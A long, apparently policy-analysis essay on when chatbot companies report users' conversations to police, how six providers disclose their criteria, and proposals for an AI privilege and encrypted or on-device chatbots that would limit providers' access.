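6. The company discloses what types of information it hands over and sends only what is necessary (required).
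7. The state separately controls any use of the chat to punish the user for the chat itself (recommended).
8. The company explains its criteria and procedures beforehand (required) and tells the user about the report once the danger has passed (recommended).

The second and third criteria have an exception for someone who reveals concrete preparations, such as getting a weapon or scouting a location, without giving a date or a target. A human must also have confirmed that the person intends to attack and has a realistic chance of carrying it out.

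Judged on the reported messages alone, the Florida referral does well on the first three criteria, because the woman named a target, mentioned a gun and wrote "right now". If she had then acted, a reviewer who had read those messages and done nothing would have found that hard to justify. News reports don't give the time Anthropic contacted the police, so it's hard to say whether the danger was still imminent by then.

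The referral fails the fourth criterion, though, because Anthropic, like every other company, had not published which facts determine whether it reports a user. Read literally, the framework therefore implies that none of these companies can currently justify reporting anyone, however obvious the danger. That can't be right, because a company that learns of a murder plan should report it even if its policy page is vague. Publishing the criteria is better understood as a duty to all users than as a condition for each report.

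### What six companies tell their users

To see how far companies disclose such conditions, Cheon and colleagues collected public documents in October 2026 from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI, and analysed 27 of them. Three of the authors independently judged each company on eight points: the first six criteria, advance notice and later notification. They left out the seventh criterion because only the state can meet it. All three eventually agreed on 41 of the 48 judgments, and the majority decided the rest.

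| Company | What it may report or disclose | Who decides | Named recipient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Imminent and credible risk of harm to others, under its safety notice | Trained staff | Police |
| Anthropic | Serious harm to any person or to property | Not stated, beyond a "good-faith belief" | Government and police |
| Microsoft | Emergencies involving death or serious injury; crimes against the company, its employees or its customers | Not stated, beyond the company's belief | Police |
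| Meta | Emergencies, fraud, threats to rights or property, and other situations | Not stated, beyond a "good faith belief" | Police, other authorities and third parties |
| Google | Harm to the rights, property or safety of Google, its users or the public | Not stated, beyond a "good-faith belief" | None |
| xAI | Risks to rights, property or personal safety | Not stated | None |

OpenAI discloses the most. Its April 2026 notice describes automated detection, a review by trained staff who look at the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, and a deeper investigation using "structured criteria", which OpenAI doesn't publish. It then notifies the police if the risk is imminent and credible. OpenAI says its criteria are flexible because a user may not spell out the target, means and timing of an attack.

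OpenAI's narrow standard comes from the document that deals specifically with reports. Its privacy policy, updated in September 2026, also allows the company to share personal data with governments to protect its rights or property, or when it decides "in our sole discretion" that someone has broken its terms. Cheon and colleagues gave priority to the first document. If the privacy policy takes priority instead, none of the six companies limits its reports to risks to life or safety.

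Anthropic's documents have a similar problem. TechSpot and Gizmodo both attributed the Florida report to an exception for emergencies that threaten death or physical injury. Cheon and colleagues did not count Anthropic's version of that exception, because it appears in a policy on government requests, and no government had requested this chat. The broader standard in the company's privacy policy also covers serious harm to property. Anthropic's reports also go beyond threats of violence. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how the company disrupted operations that included cyberattacks, fraud and biological misuse, and says that Anthropic shared intelligence with the authorities "where appropriate".

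None of the six companies requires that the person or place at risk be identifiable, and none says that it tells users after reporting them. Five of the six have a general policy of telling users when a government asks for their data. Users may therefore be more likely to learn about a police request for their data than about a report the company makes on its own initiative.

The study examined companies' policies and did not observe what they do, a limitation stated in the paper. Practice and policy can differ. In the Florida case, investigators described a human decision before the report, a step Anthropic's documents don't mention. A company can also publish an excellent policy and ignore it. The agreement among the three evaluators is only modest reassurance, because they all worked from the same guidelines and agreed least on severity, information minimisation and advance notice. The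 documents also varied in scope, since the law enforcement pages of Google, Microsoft and Meta each cover the whole company and not just its chatbot. The study did not look at the version of Grok, xAI's chatbot, that runs inside the social network X.

Nobody outside the companies knows how many users they report, and the figures OpenAI and Anthropic publish cover only government requests. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic reports Florida woman's Claude 'diary' threat to shoot up sheriff's office*, counts the Florida woman's chat as at least the third such conversation to reach the police since August, but that count includes only cases that became news.

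Christakis (2026), in a paper on governments' access to chatbot conversations that Cheon and colleagues summarise, makes the same complaint more broadly. Christakis argues that companies decide on police referrals privately and at scale, under emergency rules that Congress designed for email, and disclose little about their criteria, referral numbers or error rates. The numbers would be the easiest to publish, because a yearly count of reports, and of how many led the police to a real danger, would not help an attacker avoid detection.

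### Self-harm

OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, and Cheon and colleagues found nothing later that changed this. The other five companies' documents do not rule out sending a suicidal user's chat to the police.

There are good reasons for a separate rule. Suicide is not a crime in most countries, so the police have no crime to investigate. Cheon and colleagues also cite Richards and others (2019), who found through interviews that fear of coercive intervention can lead people to hide suicidal thoughts from their doctors. They also cite Marks (2019), who warns that automated suicide detection on social media can lead to confrontations with police and unnecessary hospitalisation.

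Some companies alert someone closer to the user instead. In May 2026 OpenAI introduced a "Trusted Contact", whom a user chooses in advance. If the monitoring system detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify this person. Trained staff then aim to review the case within an hour. Any alert leaves out what the user wrote. Meta alerts teenagers' parents after a manual review, and says it will err on the side of alerting them when a teenager's intent is unclear.

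These schemes give the user much more information than the police referral policies do. They also show that companies can describe who reviews a chat and what is passed on without making the system useless. But suicidal and violent intentions overlap, as they did when Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself. A user who writes about a gun and being "done" could be a danger to herself, to others or to nobody, and the reviewer has to choose a category before knowing which.

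### Why most flagged chats are harmless

Real plans for violence are so rare that even a very accurate detector flags mostly harmless chats. An example with invented numbers shows how far human review can correct this. Suppose 100 out of a billion chats reveal a real plan for violence. The detector catches 90 percent of these and wrongly flags 0.01 percent of the other chats. Reviewers then keep 90 percent of the real cases they see and clear 99 percent of the false ones.

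| Point in the process | Real plans | Harmless chats | Share that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All chats | 100 | 999,999,900 | 1 in 10 million |
| After automated detection | 90 | about 100,000 | about 0.09% |
| After human review | 81 | about 1,000 | about 7.5% |

Human review raises the share of real cases more than eightyfold. But the police would still receive about 1,081 reports, of which only 81 concerned a real plan, and they would get no report on 19 of the original 100 plans.

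The reviewers' job is harder than these percentages suggest. At ten minutes a chat, a full-time reviewer would typically read for about a month between real cases, which makes it hard to stay alert or learn from experience. The example also assumes that reviewers are just as good at clearing chats that the software wrongly flagged, but very realistic fiction might fool the reviewers too.

A company could set a stricter threshold. If its reviewers cleared 99.9 percent of the false cases but kept only 60 percent of the real ones, the police would receive 54 real cases and about 100 false ones, so over a third of the reports would be real. Compared with the original example, this would spare about 900 harmless people but miss 27 more plans. Loosening the threshold soon stops being worthwhile. If reviewers kept 95 percent of the real cases but cleared only 95 percent of the false ones, they would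 catch four or five more plans than in the original example and send about 4,000 more harmless people to the police.

Whether finding 27 plans justifies 900 mistaken reports depends on what the police do with the reports. If an officer visits, talks calmly with the user and leaves, it probably does, since that is about 33 mistaken visits for each additional plan found. If each report can lead to an arrest and a felony charge, the answer is much less clear. Under a law like Florida's, a user who never planned anything might still be convicted of making a threat. A use restriction that kept referred chats out of such prosecutions would therefore make a lower threshold easier to defend.

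The company can also use different thresholds for different responses. Cheon and colleagues would generally contact the police only about imminent threats to an identifiable target, and handle other worrying chats with warnings, account restrictions or information about counselling. A mistaken warning harms a user far less than a mistaken police report, so the company can tolerate more of them. But this approach might not have stopped Van Rootselaar, who opened another account after her first was banned.

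### Do reports prevent violence or keep people quiet?

The best argument for referral is that people do sometimes tell a chatbot about real plans. In August 2026 a Florida man was arrested after OpenAI reported to the FBI that he had repeatedly described to ChatGPT, in detail, how he would murder his ex-girlfriend. *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident database, concludes that OpenAI's report plausibly prevented harm. It is hard to claim more than that, because nobody can know what he would have done if OpenAI had not reported him.

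Several mental-health and law-enforcement leaders who specialize in assessing threats also told Mother Jones (2026) that high-risk cases involving chatbots were increasing, although only a few had ended in attacks. Their view has some value because they see cases that never become public. But chatbot use has also grown quickly, so more dangerous people would mention chatbots even if the danger itself had not changed.

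A report may also add little to what the police already know. According to Mother Jones, local police knew of other worrying behaviour by Van Rootselaar before the shooting. A report from OpenAI might have given them the information they still needed to act, or they might have filed it without acting.

The main worry about referral is that it will silence people who need help, but no study has yet measured whether chatbot users say less after learning that companies report people. Cheon and colleagues acknowledge that they rely on research about government surveillance. Penney (2016) found that views of privacy-sensitive Wikipedia articles fell after Edward Snowden revealed the scale of American surveillance in 2013, and Marthews and Tucker (2014) found that searches also fell for terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the government. In a survey by Penney (2017), most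 respondents said they would search more cautiously if they knew the government was watching what people do online.

This is decent evidence that people change their behaviour when they think the state is watching. It's weaker evidence about someone in distress at five in the morning, who may not be thinking about policy. The evidence from the therapy cases is also mixed, since Hayes kept describing how he would kill his supervisor after clinicians had warned him that they might report it. Referral by a company is also narrower than mass surveillance, at least if the company really limits it to serious threats.

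Publicity could change this, because few users read a privacy policy but many will have seen a headline about a woman whose "diary" got her arrested. Sheriff Marceno told users that "you are never truly anonymous", which may discourage a few people from making threats and a larger number from admitting to violent thoughts they want help with. Some of those who stay silent will be planning attacks, and the software will then have nothing to detect. Providers could measure these effects by comparing how often users mention violent or suicidal thoughts before and after a widely reported arrest.

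## Proposals for a new AI privilege and what each does to monitoring

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wants the law to protect conversations with AI as it protects conversations with doctors and lawyers. He also wants OpenAI to keep scanning its users' conversations for serious threats. The two are compatible, since a lawyer can warn the police about a client without ending the client's privilege. But lawyers have detailed rules for this, and Altman's proposal omits most of the equivalent rules for AI.

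### What Altman asked for

Altman raised the idea on 5 June 2025, while OpenAI was fighting the order to keep deleted chats. In a post on X quoted by Roth and Wexler, he wrote that talking to an AI "should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor". In a July interview he said that no therapist-style privilege covers ChatGPT. According to eWeek's *Sam Altman's Most Honest AI Interview Ever Is Wild*, he also said he was "very afraid" of surveillance, because governments will want to monitor AI use to stop bombs and bioweapons. Barczentewicz's *AI privilege and ChatGPT encryption* quotes another version of the idea, which refers to "your AI doctor or AI lawyer" and could cover only chatbots acting in those roles.

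Altman (2025) gave the fullest version that September in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*. He wrote that OpenAI was developing features to keep users' data private even from its employees. He added that the protection would have exceptions, "like privilege in other categories". Automated systems would look for serious misuse, and people might review the most critical risks, such as threats to someone's life, plans to harm others or a massive cyberattack.

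Altman described when OpenAI may look at a chat, but he didn't propose an exception to privilege in the usual sense, which lets a court use the conversation. Privilege has never stopped lawyers from reading what their clients send them. He didn't say whether OpenAI would call the police about an adult after looking at a chat, whether prosecutors could use what it sent them, whether the scanning would make the user lose the privilege, or whether the privilege would belong to the user or to OpenAI.

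He was more definite about teenagers. He said that if a user under 18 was suicidal, OpenAI would try to reach the parents and, if it couldn't, would contact the authorities if harm was imminent. Six days earlier, he had called this a reasonable option but "not yet" OpenAI's final position, according to The Singju Post's *Transcript of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s interview on The Tucker Carlson Show* (2025). A company can change its policy that quickly, which is one reason to put the exceptions in a statute.

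It's hard to tell how much OpenAI still wants a privilege. Altman wrote in 2025 that the company was advocating for one with policymakers. The policy agenda OpenAI (2026) published in June doesn't list it as a priority, though the company calls the list "not exhaustive". Two months later OpenAI argued in court that a user had consented to the possible disclosure of her prompts, as MediaPost reported. That may be a good defence under contract law, but it fits poorly with the confidentiality most people expect from a doctor.

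### The case for a privilege

Supporters mostly argue that privilege lets people speak candidly, the same reason courts give for protecting conversations with lawyers and therapists. Alexander Kolodin, an Arizona legislator and attorney who sponsored a bill on the subject, told a committee that good medical or legal advice requires a frank conversation, including about things people may not know they did wrong (Sievers, 2026, *Legislature tackles AI regulation as lawmakers warn part-time session can’t keep pace*).

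Robbins replies in *Against an AI Privilege* that people already tell unprotected services a great deal, so any gain in candour from a privilege is speculative. But nobody can count the people who hold back, whether with AI or in therapy.

A better argument for a privilege is based on equality, and it would hold even if the privilege changed nobody's behaviour. A lawyer's questions to Claude are probably protected, but the same questions from a client acting alone probably aren't. In Above the Law's *AI Research Can Be Used Against Clients In Court. It Shouldn’t Be* (2026), a lawyer with over thirty years in small practice says she wants her clients to use AI because their own work helps her take on large energy companies. She asks why the law can't "speak a privilege into existence".

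In federal court, as Roth and Wexler point out, any district judge could recognise a new privilege. Ward (2025), in *AI Conversations Feel Private. Could They Be Privileged?*, thinks this unlikely. Federal courts often apply four conditions from the evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore:

1. The speaker communicated in confidence.
2. The relationship can't work properly without confidentiality.
3. The community thinks the relationship deserves careful protection.
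4. Disclosure would harm the relationship more than it would help the court decide the case correctly.

Conversations with a chatbot are hard to fit to the second and later conditions, because it isn't clear whether the user's relationship is with the chatbot, a particular version of the model, or the company. Ward also notes that courts have been reluctant to recognise a privilege between parents and children, even though nobody disputes the value of that relationship. In 2007 an academic proposed a privilege for search-engine queries, but apparently no one has litigated it.

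### Robbins's objections

Ira Robbins, a law professor at American University, wrote the article that Rakoff cited in *Heppner*. He starts from the premise that no human owes the user anything. Lawyers and therapists have a duty to keep secrets, and a licensing body can punish them for breaking it, whereas an AI company has terms of service, which it can change. This is a strong reason for courts not to invent a privilege now, but a weaker reason for legislatures to hold back, because they could impose a duty of secrecy in the statute that creates the privilege.

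Robbins also argues that courts could not sort chats by purpose, because people ask chatbots about a lease, a rash and a recipe in one sitting. He thinks sorting "at internet scale" would be unworkable and that a "legal mode" would invite people to mislabel their chats. The task is smaller than that suggests, since a court needs to sort only the chats that someone demands, and lawyers already do this with mixed-purpose emails. Scale is still a problem in a case as large as the New York Times's.

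Peter Swire, a law professor at Georgia Tech, told Quartz in *Sam Altman knows people don't want to chat a snitch* that he could imagine a privilege in "limited circumstances", after a "clear announcement" that the chatbot will act as an attorney or doctor. Both sides would then know which conversations are privileged, which would make sorting them easier. But a representative of the American Psychological Association has asked Congress to prohibit AI from misrepresenting itself as a psychologist or therapist, and Robbins worries about companies marketing a "confidential therapist" to people who need a human one. The announcement Swire describes could be what they want to stop.

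A privilege would also keep some evidence from courts, including evidence that Robbins fears people would hide on purpose by passing it through a chatbot. Existing law partly addresses this, since uploading an old invoice to ChatGPT would not make it privileged, just as giving it to a lawyer does not. But a new confession made to a chatbot would be kept from the court.

Legislators should worry most about the objection that the privilege would protect the company. Regulators and injured people need to see what chatbots told users, and Robbins expects a broad privilege to hide it. Law professor Jonah Perlin adds a commercial motive in Bloomberg Law's *No, Generative AI Didn’t Just Kill the Attorney-Client Privilege* (2025). He argues that users who felt safe would share more, which could improve the companies' profits. Chat logs are already central to the lawsuits against OpenAI after Tumbler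 Ridge.

Robbins would rather have legislatures pass confidentiality rules for sensitive uses such as crisis support. The rules would limit what companies keep and reuse, require independent audits, and penalize companies that falsely describe chats as privileged. A judge would supervise disclosure in emergencies. Courts could still obtain the chats, using redactions and protective orders to limit the harm.

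Robbins would restrain the company and give courts access, which is nearly the reverse of Altman's plan to keep courts out and let the company monitor conversations. When someone may be about to shoot, a company that has to find a judge first could easily be too late, so Robbins's statute would need to let it call the police and have a judge review the decision afterwards.

### Making the company a fiduciary

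If the missing duty is the main obstacle, a legislature could create the duty first and decide about privilege later. A fiduciary, such as a lawyer or a physician, is someone the law requires to act in another person's interests. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) proposes holding companies to the same standard when they design and deploy chatbots that present themselves as advisers. The companies would have to disclose conflicts of interest, put users' wellbeing ahead of keeping them engaged, and not share or exploit users' information in ways that harm them.

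Erickson treats privilege as part of a fiduciary's role, but some fiduciaries don't have it. Investment advisers, one of the paper's own examples, owe fiduciary duties, yet no general federal privilege protects what clients tell them. A fiduciary duty would therefore answer Robbins's first objection, but it wouldn't by itself keep chats out of court.

The duty could still improve monitoring. A loyal adviser can report a client who is about to hurt someone, as lawyers do, but shouldn't use the client's secrets to sell advertising. So the duty gives a legislature a principled reason to allow safety scanning and restrict other uses of the same text. Erickson's own exception is too loose for this purpose because it would let companies share information without permission in "extraordinary circumstances (such as criminal investigations)". Government requests for chats have grown so quickly that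 criminal investigations are no longer extraordinary, and users have the most to lose in them.

### Arizona's one-sentence bill

Arizona's legislature has come fairly close to creating an AI privilege. The state House of Representatives' *House Bill 2410* (2026) would privilege a person's communication with an AI if that person would have had a privilege when seeking the advice "from a human professional". The operative text is a single sentence, with no definitions and no mention of monitoring, waiver or danger.

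Four Republicans and one Democrat sponsored the bill. A committee approved it 6–0 on 12 February 2026, and the House passed it 53–4 on 23 February, according to the Arizona State Senate's *Fact Sheet for H.B. 2410* (2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee held it on 11 March without a vote. The legislative tracker BillTrack50 (2026) lists it as dead from 14 June.

Kolodin kept the bill short on purpose. He told the committee that a part-time legislature can't keep up with AI, and that the bill would let courts work out the details. American privilege law has usually developed that way, but this bill would have given courts very little guidance. One judge could have imagined the human professional meeting the user in a private office, which would make the chatbot's terms of service irrelevant. Another could have imagined a professional who recorded everything and reserved the right to call the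 police, and found no privilege.

A state law also would not cover the cases that have caused the most alarm. Ward explains that a state AI privilege would not apply in federal prosecutions. Even if New York had passed the same bill, it would not have helped Heppner or Kim.

Another bill, New Jersey's A5607, comes closer to Robbins's approach (Giella, 2026, *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*). It would restrict the use of chat logs for advertising, training and profiling, and generally limit their retention to two years. It would also make providers liable for injuries to users even if they had taken all reasonable care, which would give them a good reason to monitor more. The bill went to the Assembly Appropriations Committee in October 2026 and was still there in mid-November.

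A New York bill, S7263, would prohibit chatbots from giving any legal or medical advice, and a Senate committee has approved it 6–0, according to StateScoop's *New York considers bill that would ban chatbots from giving legal, medical*. Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* notes that many 2026 chatbot bills would require reporting on particular categories of user speech. Providers would need to detect that speech to report on it, so these bills would tend to entrench scanning whether or not conversations with AI become privileged.

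### What happened when accountants asked

Accountants have already tried to get the protection that lawyers have, with different results in the United States and Britain.

In 1998, Congress gave a privilege to tax advisers who aren't lawyers, in section 7525 of the tax code. The drafting resembles Arizona's, because it protects tax advice to the extent that the advice would have been privileged coming from a lawyer. But Congress added limits that Arizona left out. Federal law must authorise the adviser to practise before the Internal Revenue Service, which means the government can discipline the adviser. Taxpayers can claim the privilege only in noncriminal tax matters before that agency, or noncriminal tax cases in federal court that involve the United States. It doesn't cover written communications promoting tax shelters.

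A chatbot privilege on this model would be easy to reconcile with police referrals, because prosecutors could use everything, and it would still be useful in a divorce or an employment dispute. But people can't always tell whether they will end up in a civil or a criminal case. A taxpayer who speaks openly to an accountant about a civil audit loses the protection if the matter turns criminal, which is when they would need it most.

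In *R (Prudential plc) v Special Commissioner of Income Tax* (2013), the UK Supreme Court refused, by five to two, to extend legal privilege beyond lawyers. The insurer Prudential had taken advice on tax law from the accountants PricewaterhouseCoopers, and a tax inspector demanded documents about it. Prudential argued that the same advice from a solicitor would have been privileged.

The majority accepted that Prudential's argument was logical. If the privilege exists so that clients can get legal advice, it is odd that it should depend on which profession gives the advice. But the judges left the change to Parliament because they could not predict the consequences of extending the privilege or say clearly which other professions would qualify, and because Parliament had legislated on the understanding that it covered only lawyers.

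Lord Sumption, dissenting, thought that the nature of the advice should decide whether privilege applies. His dissent is probably the best judicial statement of the idea behind Altman's proposal, but it wouldn't cover a chatbot, because he limited the privilege to advisers whose profession ordinarily includes giving legal advice. Supporters of an AI privilege would do better to seek a statute modeled on section 7525 than to hope for a bolder court.

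### Four designs compared

There are four kinds of proposal. Robbins wants no new privilege, with or without confidentiality rules. Roth and Wexler want courts to apply existing doctrine case by case, using the necessity test and work-product protection. Arizona's bill would have created a privilege limited to legal, medical, therapeutic and similar uses, and Swire proposes a narrower version. Altman's proposal, read broadly, is a privilege for all chats.

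The table shows what each would do if the legislature added nothing else.

| | No new privilege | Existing doctrine, case by case | Legal, medical or therapeutic use | All chats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Civil subpoena | Reaches relevant chats, subject to other laws | Fails for chats a lawyer's advice required or a litigant made for the case | Fails for qualifying parts; the parties argue about the rest | Fails for nearly everything |
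| Warrant | Police can seize and use the chats | Police can seize them; a filter team or judge removes protected ones | The same, with more to remove | Police can seize them, but prosecutors can use few |
| Automated scanning | Allowed | Allowed, but may weaken the user's claim | Allowed, with the same risk | Allowed, with the same risk |
| Referral to police | Allowed, and prosecutors can use the chat | Allowed; courts may disagree about use at trial | The same, for more chats | The same, for nearly all chats |
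| Lawsuit against the provider | Plaintiffs can seek the logs | Mostly the same | Outsiders may lose the most revealing chats | Outsiders may lose nearly all the logs |

None of the designs stops a company from scanning conversations or calling the police, since only a duty of confidentiality could do that. The designs differ most in civil cases, so the choice between them probably matters more to divorcing couples and injured families than to a safety team.

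A privilege for all chats is the hardest to defend because it would cover a lot of routine work that few people would expect to keep from a court. Quartz reports that researchers from OpenAI and Harvard found that about 77 percent of ChatGPT conversations concern practical guidance, writing or looking for information, while 1.9 percent of messages concern relationships and social or emotional issues. Those categories don't show how many people ask legal or medical questions.

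A limited privilege fits the reasons for having one much better, but it would cause more disputes over individual chats than any other design. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Privilege* raises other questions such a law would have to settle, including what happens to a chatbot's stored memories of a user and to records of an AI agent's actions. If a chatbot remembers from a privileged conversation that the user is facing eviction, and mentions it later while helping with a budget, that information is now in an unprotected chat.

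The case-by-case design needs no legislation and puts the burden of proof on the person claiming protection. It leaves out most people with medical or emotional problems, and users can't know during a conversation what a judge will later find necessary.

### One chat, four devices

A legislature could add rules to any of these designs to reconcile secrecy with monitoring. A hypothetical chat shows what each rule would do. A roofer discovers that his business partner has emptied their joint account. At 4 p.m. he writes to a chatbot: "We never signed anything. Can I still sue him for half? He gets home at six, and I've got my brother's gun. He won't live to spend it." Software flags the message, a reviewer reads all of it, and the provider calls the police.

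Under Arizona's bill, the result would have depended on which professional the judge thought the chatbot was standing in for, though the roofer had no particular profession in mind when he sent his message. According to the Senate's fact sheet, Arizona's privilege for behavioural-health clients doesn't apply when their condition indicates a "clear and imminent danger" to themselves or others. The fact sheet lists no such exception for lawyers. The threat would probably have been usable if the chatbot stood in for a therapist. If it stood in for a lawyer, the roofer could have argued that he revealed a plan while asking for advice on something else, as Purcell's client did.

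The first approach is to give the privilege to the user alone. The provider could then neither waive it in its terms of service nor claim it to hide its own conduct. Lawyers' clients already have the first of these protections. Roth and Wexler cite a 2018 appeals decision in which a lawyer's accidental email did not waive the client's privilege. Under this approach, the provider's call to the police would not have waived the roofer's privilege for his question about the contract, and his partner could not demand that part of the conversation in the lawsuit over the money.

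If the roofer shoots his partner and the family sues the provider for reacting too slowly, he could keep them from seeing the chat. A privilege owned by the user therefore needs the same exception for claims about the provider's conduct that would apply in the Tumbler Ridge cases. The exception would matter less when the users themselves sue, because they can release their own chats. In one proposed class action, two ChatGPT users allege that OpenAI let "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. They would probably need to know how many chats the reviewers saw, but the privilege wouldn't cover that number because it isn't a communication.

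A second device is a rule that safety scanning doesn't end confidentiality. Without it, the partner could argue that the roofer's messages weren't confidential, since he knew or should have known that the provider's staff might read them. The New York City Bar Association's *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence, Privacy, and Privilege* supports a similar approach under existing law. The association's task force argues that courts should consider how exposed the information is in practice and distinguish a provider's internal processing from disclosure to an opponent. It accepts that the comparison with email and cloud services may be limited.

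Such a rule would have to say that scanning neither waives privilege nor prevents a chat from being confidential. If it said only that scanning "is not a waiver", it would miss the main holding in *Heppner*, because Rakoff found that the chats were never confidential and so had no privilege to waive. The rule should also cover the human review that follows a flag, or the roofer would lose his protection once a person read the message.

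The International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank, says it's hard to justify keeping chats from courts while a company examines them for training or advertising. It suggests that a credible privilege might require providers to be technically unable or legally forbidden to access protected chats. A complete ban on access would end human review, and the roofer's partner would get no warning. A legislature could instead forbid the commercial uses and permit the safety ones. It should enforce this by penalising the company, since removing the privilege would punish the roofer for the company's conduct.

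The third device, an exception for imminent violence, could mean permission to warn or permission to testify, and *Purcell* shows why a statute should specify which. Permission to warn works well here because the roofer named a time, a weapon and a person the police could identify. The provider could send the police the threat and the roofer's contact details and leave out his question about suing, which they don't need.

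If he had written only that his partner would "pay for this one day", the exception would not let the provider call the police. A rule this strict would miss some dangerous people, as OpenAI's rule missed Van Rootselaar.

If the exception permits testimony, prosecutors could read the message to a jury months later, and under a threats law like Florida's, the message could be their entire case.

A use restriction deals with that problem directly. The main American model is the federal law on addiction-treatment records, 42 U.S.C. 290dd-2, which covers treatment programmes that receive federal assistance. Congress wanted people who use illegal drugs to seek treatment without creating evidence against themselves. Unless the patient consents or a court orders otherwise, the government can't use the records to investigate or prosecute the patient, or to apply for a warrant. The ban also covers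 civil proceedings against the patient.

This law would suit chatbots badly if it were copied whole. It has no general exception for warning someone a patient has threatened, so a programme typically needs a court order or has to give the warning without identifying the person as a patient. Police could do little with a warning that didn't name the roofer. The law's bar on using records in warrant applications would also stop them from using his message to get a warrant to search for the gun.

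A chatbot version could permit the warning but restrict the evidence used afterward. Lawmakers would have to decide whether to exclude only the roofer's words or also the evidence that police find because of them. When federal prosecutors compel a witness to testify under a grant of immunity, they cannot use the testimony or anything derived from it. That rule would go too far here. If officers found the roofer outside his partner's house at six with a loaded gun, prosecutors could not use that evidence, because only the chat had sent the officers there.

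Excluding only the words gives a better result. Prosecutors could still use the gun and what the officers saw, as they could use the gasoline in *Purcell*. If the officers found him at home, calm and embarrassed, with the gun still at his brother's, there would probably be no case. But some people who meant what they wrote would go free. To reduce that risk, the statute could let a judge see the message at a hearing to protect the partner, such as one on a restraining order or on removing the gun. In *Hayes*, the Sixth Circuit likewise distinguished commitment hearings from criminal trials.

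The addiction law also has an exception that a chatbot statute could borrow. A judge may lift the restriction for good cause after weighing the public interest against the harm to the patient and to treatment, but federal regulations allow this for prosecuting a patient only when the crime is extremely serious. If the roofer killed his partner at six, a judge could probably admit the message. The Supreme Court has disliked the uncertainty that such balancing creates for clients and patients. Under a chatbot statute, that uncertainty would mainly affect users who go on to commit grave crimes, and there seems to be little reason for the law to reassure them.

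## Chatbots whose provider cannot read the conversation

The rules for the roofer's message all depend on the provider having a readable copy of it. Without one, the company would have much less to give a court, whether or not a privilege applied. OpenAI says it wants to build ChatGPT this way. In November 2025, while the company was fighting the demand for 20 million chats, its security chief, Dane Stuckey, published a plan for "client-side encryption", in which the user's device would encrypt messages. Stuckey expected this to keep chats "inaccessible to anyone else, even OpenAI". Automated systems would look for safety problems, and only serious ones, such as threats to someone's life, might go to a small team of human reviewers.

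The plan's encryption is hard to reconcile with its review of flagged chats. If a reviewer can read a flagged chat, so can OpenAI, so the encryption must allow some form of access.

### What OpenAI has released since

More than a year after Altman first talked about encryption, ordinary ChatGPT users still don't have it. In August 2025 he told reporters that OpenAI was "very serious" about it but had no timeline (quoted in Servan-Schreiber, 2025, *Encrypted ChatGPT?*).

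The nearest thing for consumers is locked chats, which OpenAI began rolling out in October 2026. The feature hides chosen conversations behind a four-digit PIN, which helps if someone else picks up the phone. *ChatGPT now lets you lock private chats with a PIN* (Tronco, 2026) reports that it adds no end-to-end encryption, leaves retention unchanged and doesn't override OpenAI's legal obligations. Users who reset a forgotten PIN lose their locked chats permanently, which is one of the main drawbacks of strong encryption, but they don't get encryption's protection against a subpoena. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* describes another new protection, which guards against outsiders who try to steal data through ChatGPT but doesn't limit OpenAI's own access.

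Business customers are closer to getting what Stuckey described. On 25 November 2026, Altman announced that a small group of them was testing Private Inference, which processes prompts in hardware that OpenAI's staff can't look into. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company has given no date for a general release, though the employee leading the project called it a first step towards "private intelligence for everyone".

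OpenAI gives up less by starting with businesses, because it already doesn't train on their data by default, while it trains on consumers' data unless they opt out. Barczentewicz points out that losing access to chats could also make memory features and some kinds of advertising harder to provide.

### Why a chatbot is harder to encrypt than a messaging app

In an encrypted messaging app, the sender's phone scrambles the message and the recipient's phone unscrambles it, so the company carrying it can't read it. With a chatbot, the recipient is a model that usually runs on the provider's computers and has to process the words to answer them. Axios' *OpenAI weighs encryption for temporary chats* (2025) explains that encrypting a message on its way to OpenAI still leaves the company with readable text that it could give to the police.

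The model can reply only after the message is decrypted. The main options differ in where decryption happens and what the provider keeps afterwards.

### Running the model on the user's device

The simplest solution is to keep the conversation on the user's own device. Anyone with a powerful enough computer can download an open-weight model, meaning one its developer has published for others to run, and use it offline. The developer never receives the conversation, so a subpoena or warrant served on the developer would yield at most a record of the download.

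Chats saved from a local model would still be on the user's computer, which police could seize with a warrant. A court could also order the owner to produce relevant conversations in a lawsuit. A local model would probably not have helped Heppner, whose documents came from a search of his home. It would have helped Kim more, since prosecutors got his prompts from OpenAI.

Models that fit on a laptop are much weaker than the best ones, which is a serious drawback for someone who needs legal help. *Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) recommends hybrid designs and sending less personal data. A phone could, for example, remove names before passing a question to a larger model. But the bookkeeper's question depends on what she did to the invoice and when, and those facts may identify her to anyone who knows the case.

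Local models also end provider monitoring altogether. The model may refuse a dangerous request, but nobody else learns that the user made it.

### Processing in sealed hardware

The second option keeps a large model in a data centre but runs it in a sealed part of the hardware, called a trusted execution environment. A typical exchange works like this:

1. The hardware produces a signed report, called an attestation, that identifies the code running inside.
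2. The user's device checks the signature and compares the code's digital fingerprint with an approved one.
3. If they match, the device encrypts the prompt so that only the sealed system can decrypt it.
4. The model answers inside the sealed system, which encrypts the reply and, if its code is written that way, keeps no copy.

Apple, Google and Meta all run such systems, according to the LessWrong post *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*. Apple uses its version, Private Cloud Compute, for some AI features on its devices. Phala's *Private Inference* advertises access to models on sealed hardware from several companies, with an attestation report and a signed receipt that customers can check.

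If the system works as described and keeps no copy of the conversation, only the user and the software running inside the system can read it. A warrant served on the provider would yield account details and perhaps login times, but no prompts or answers.

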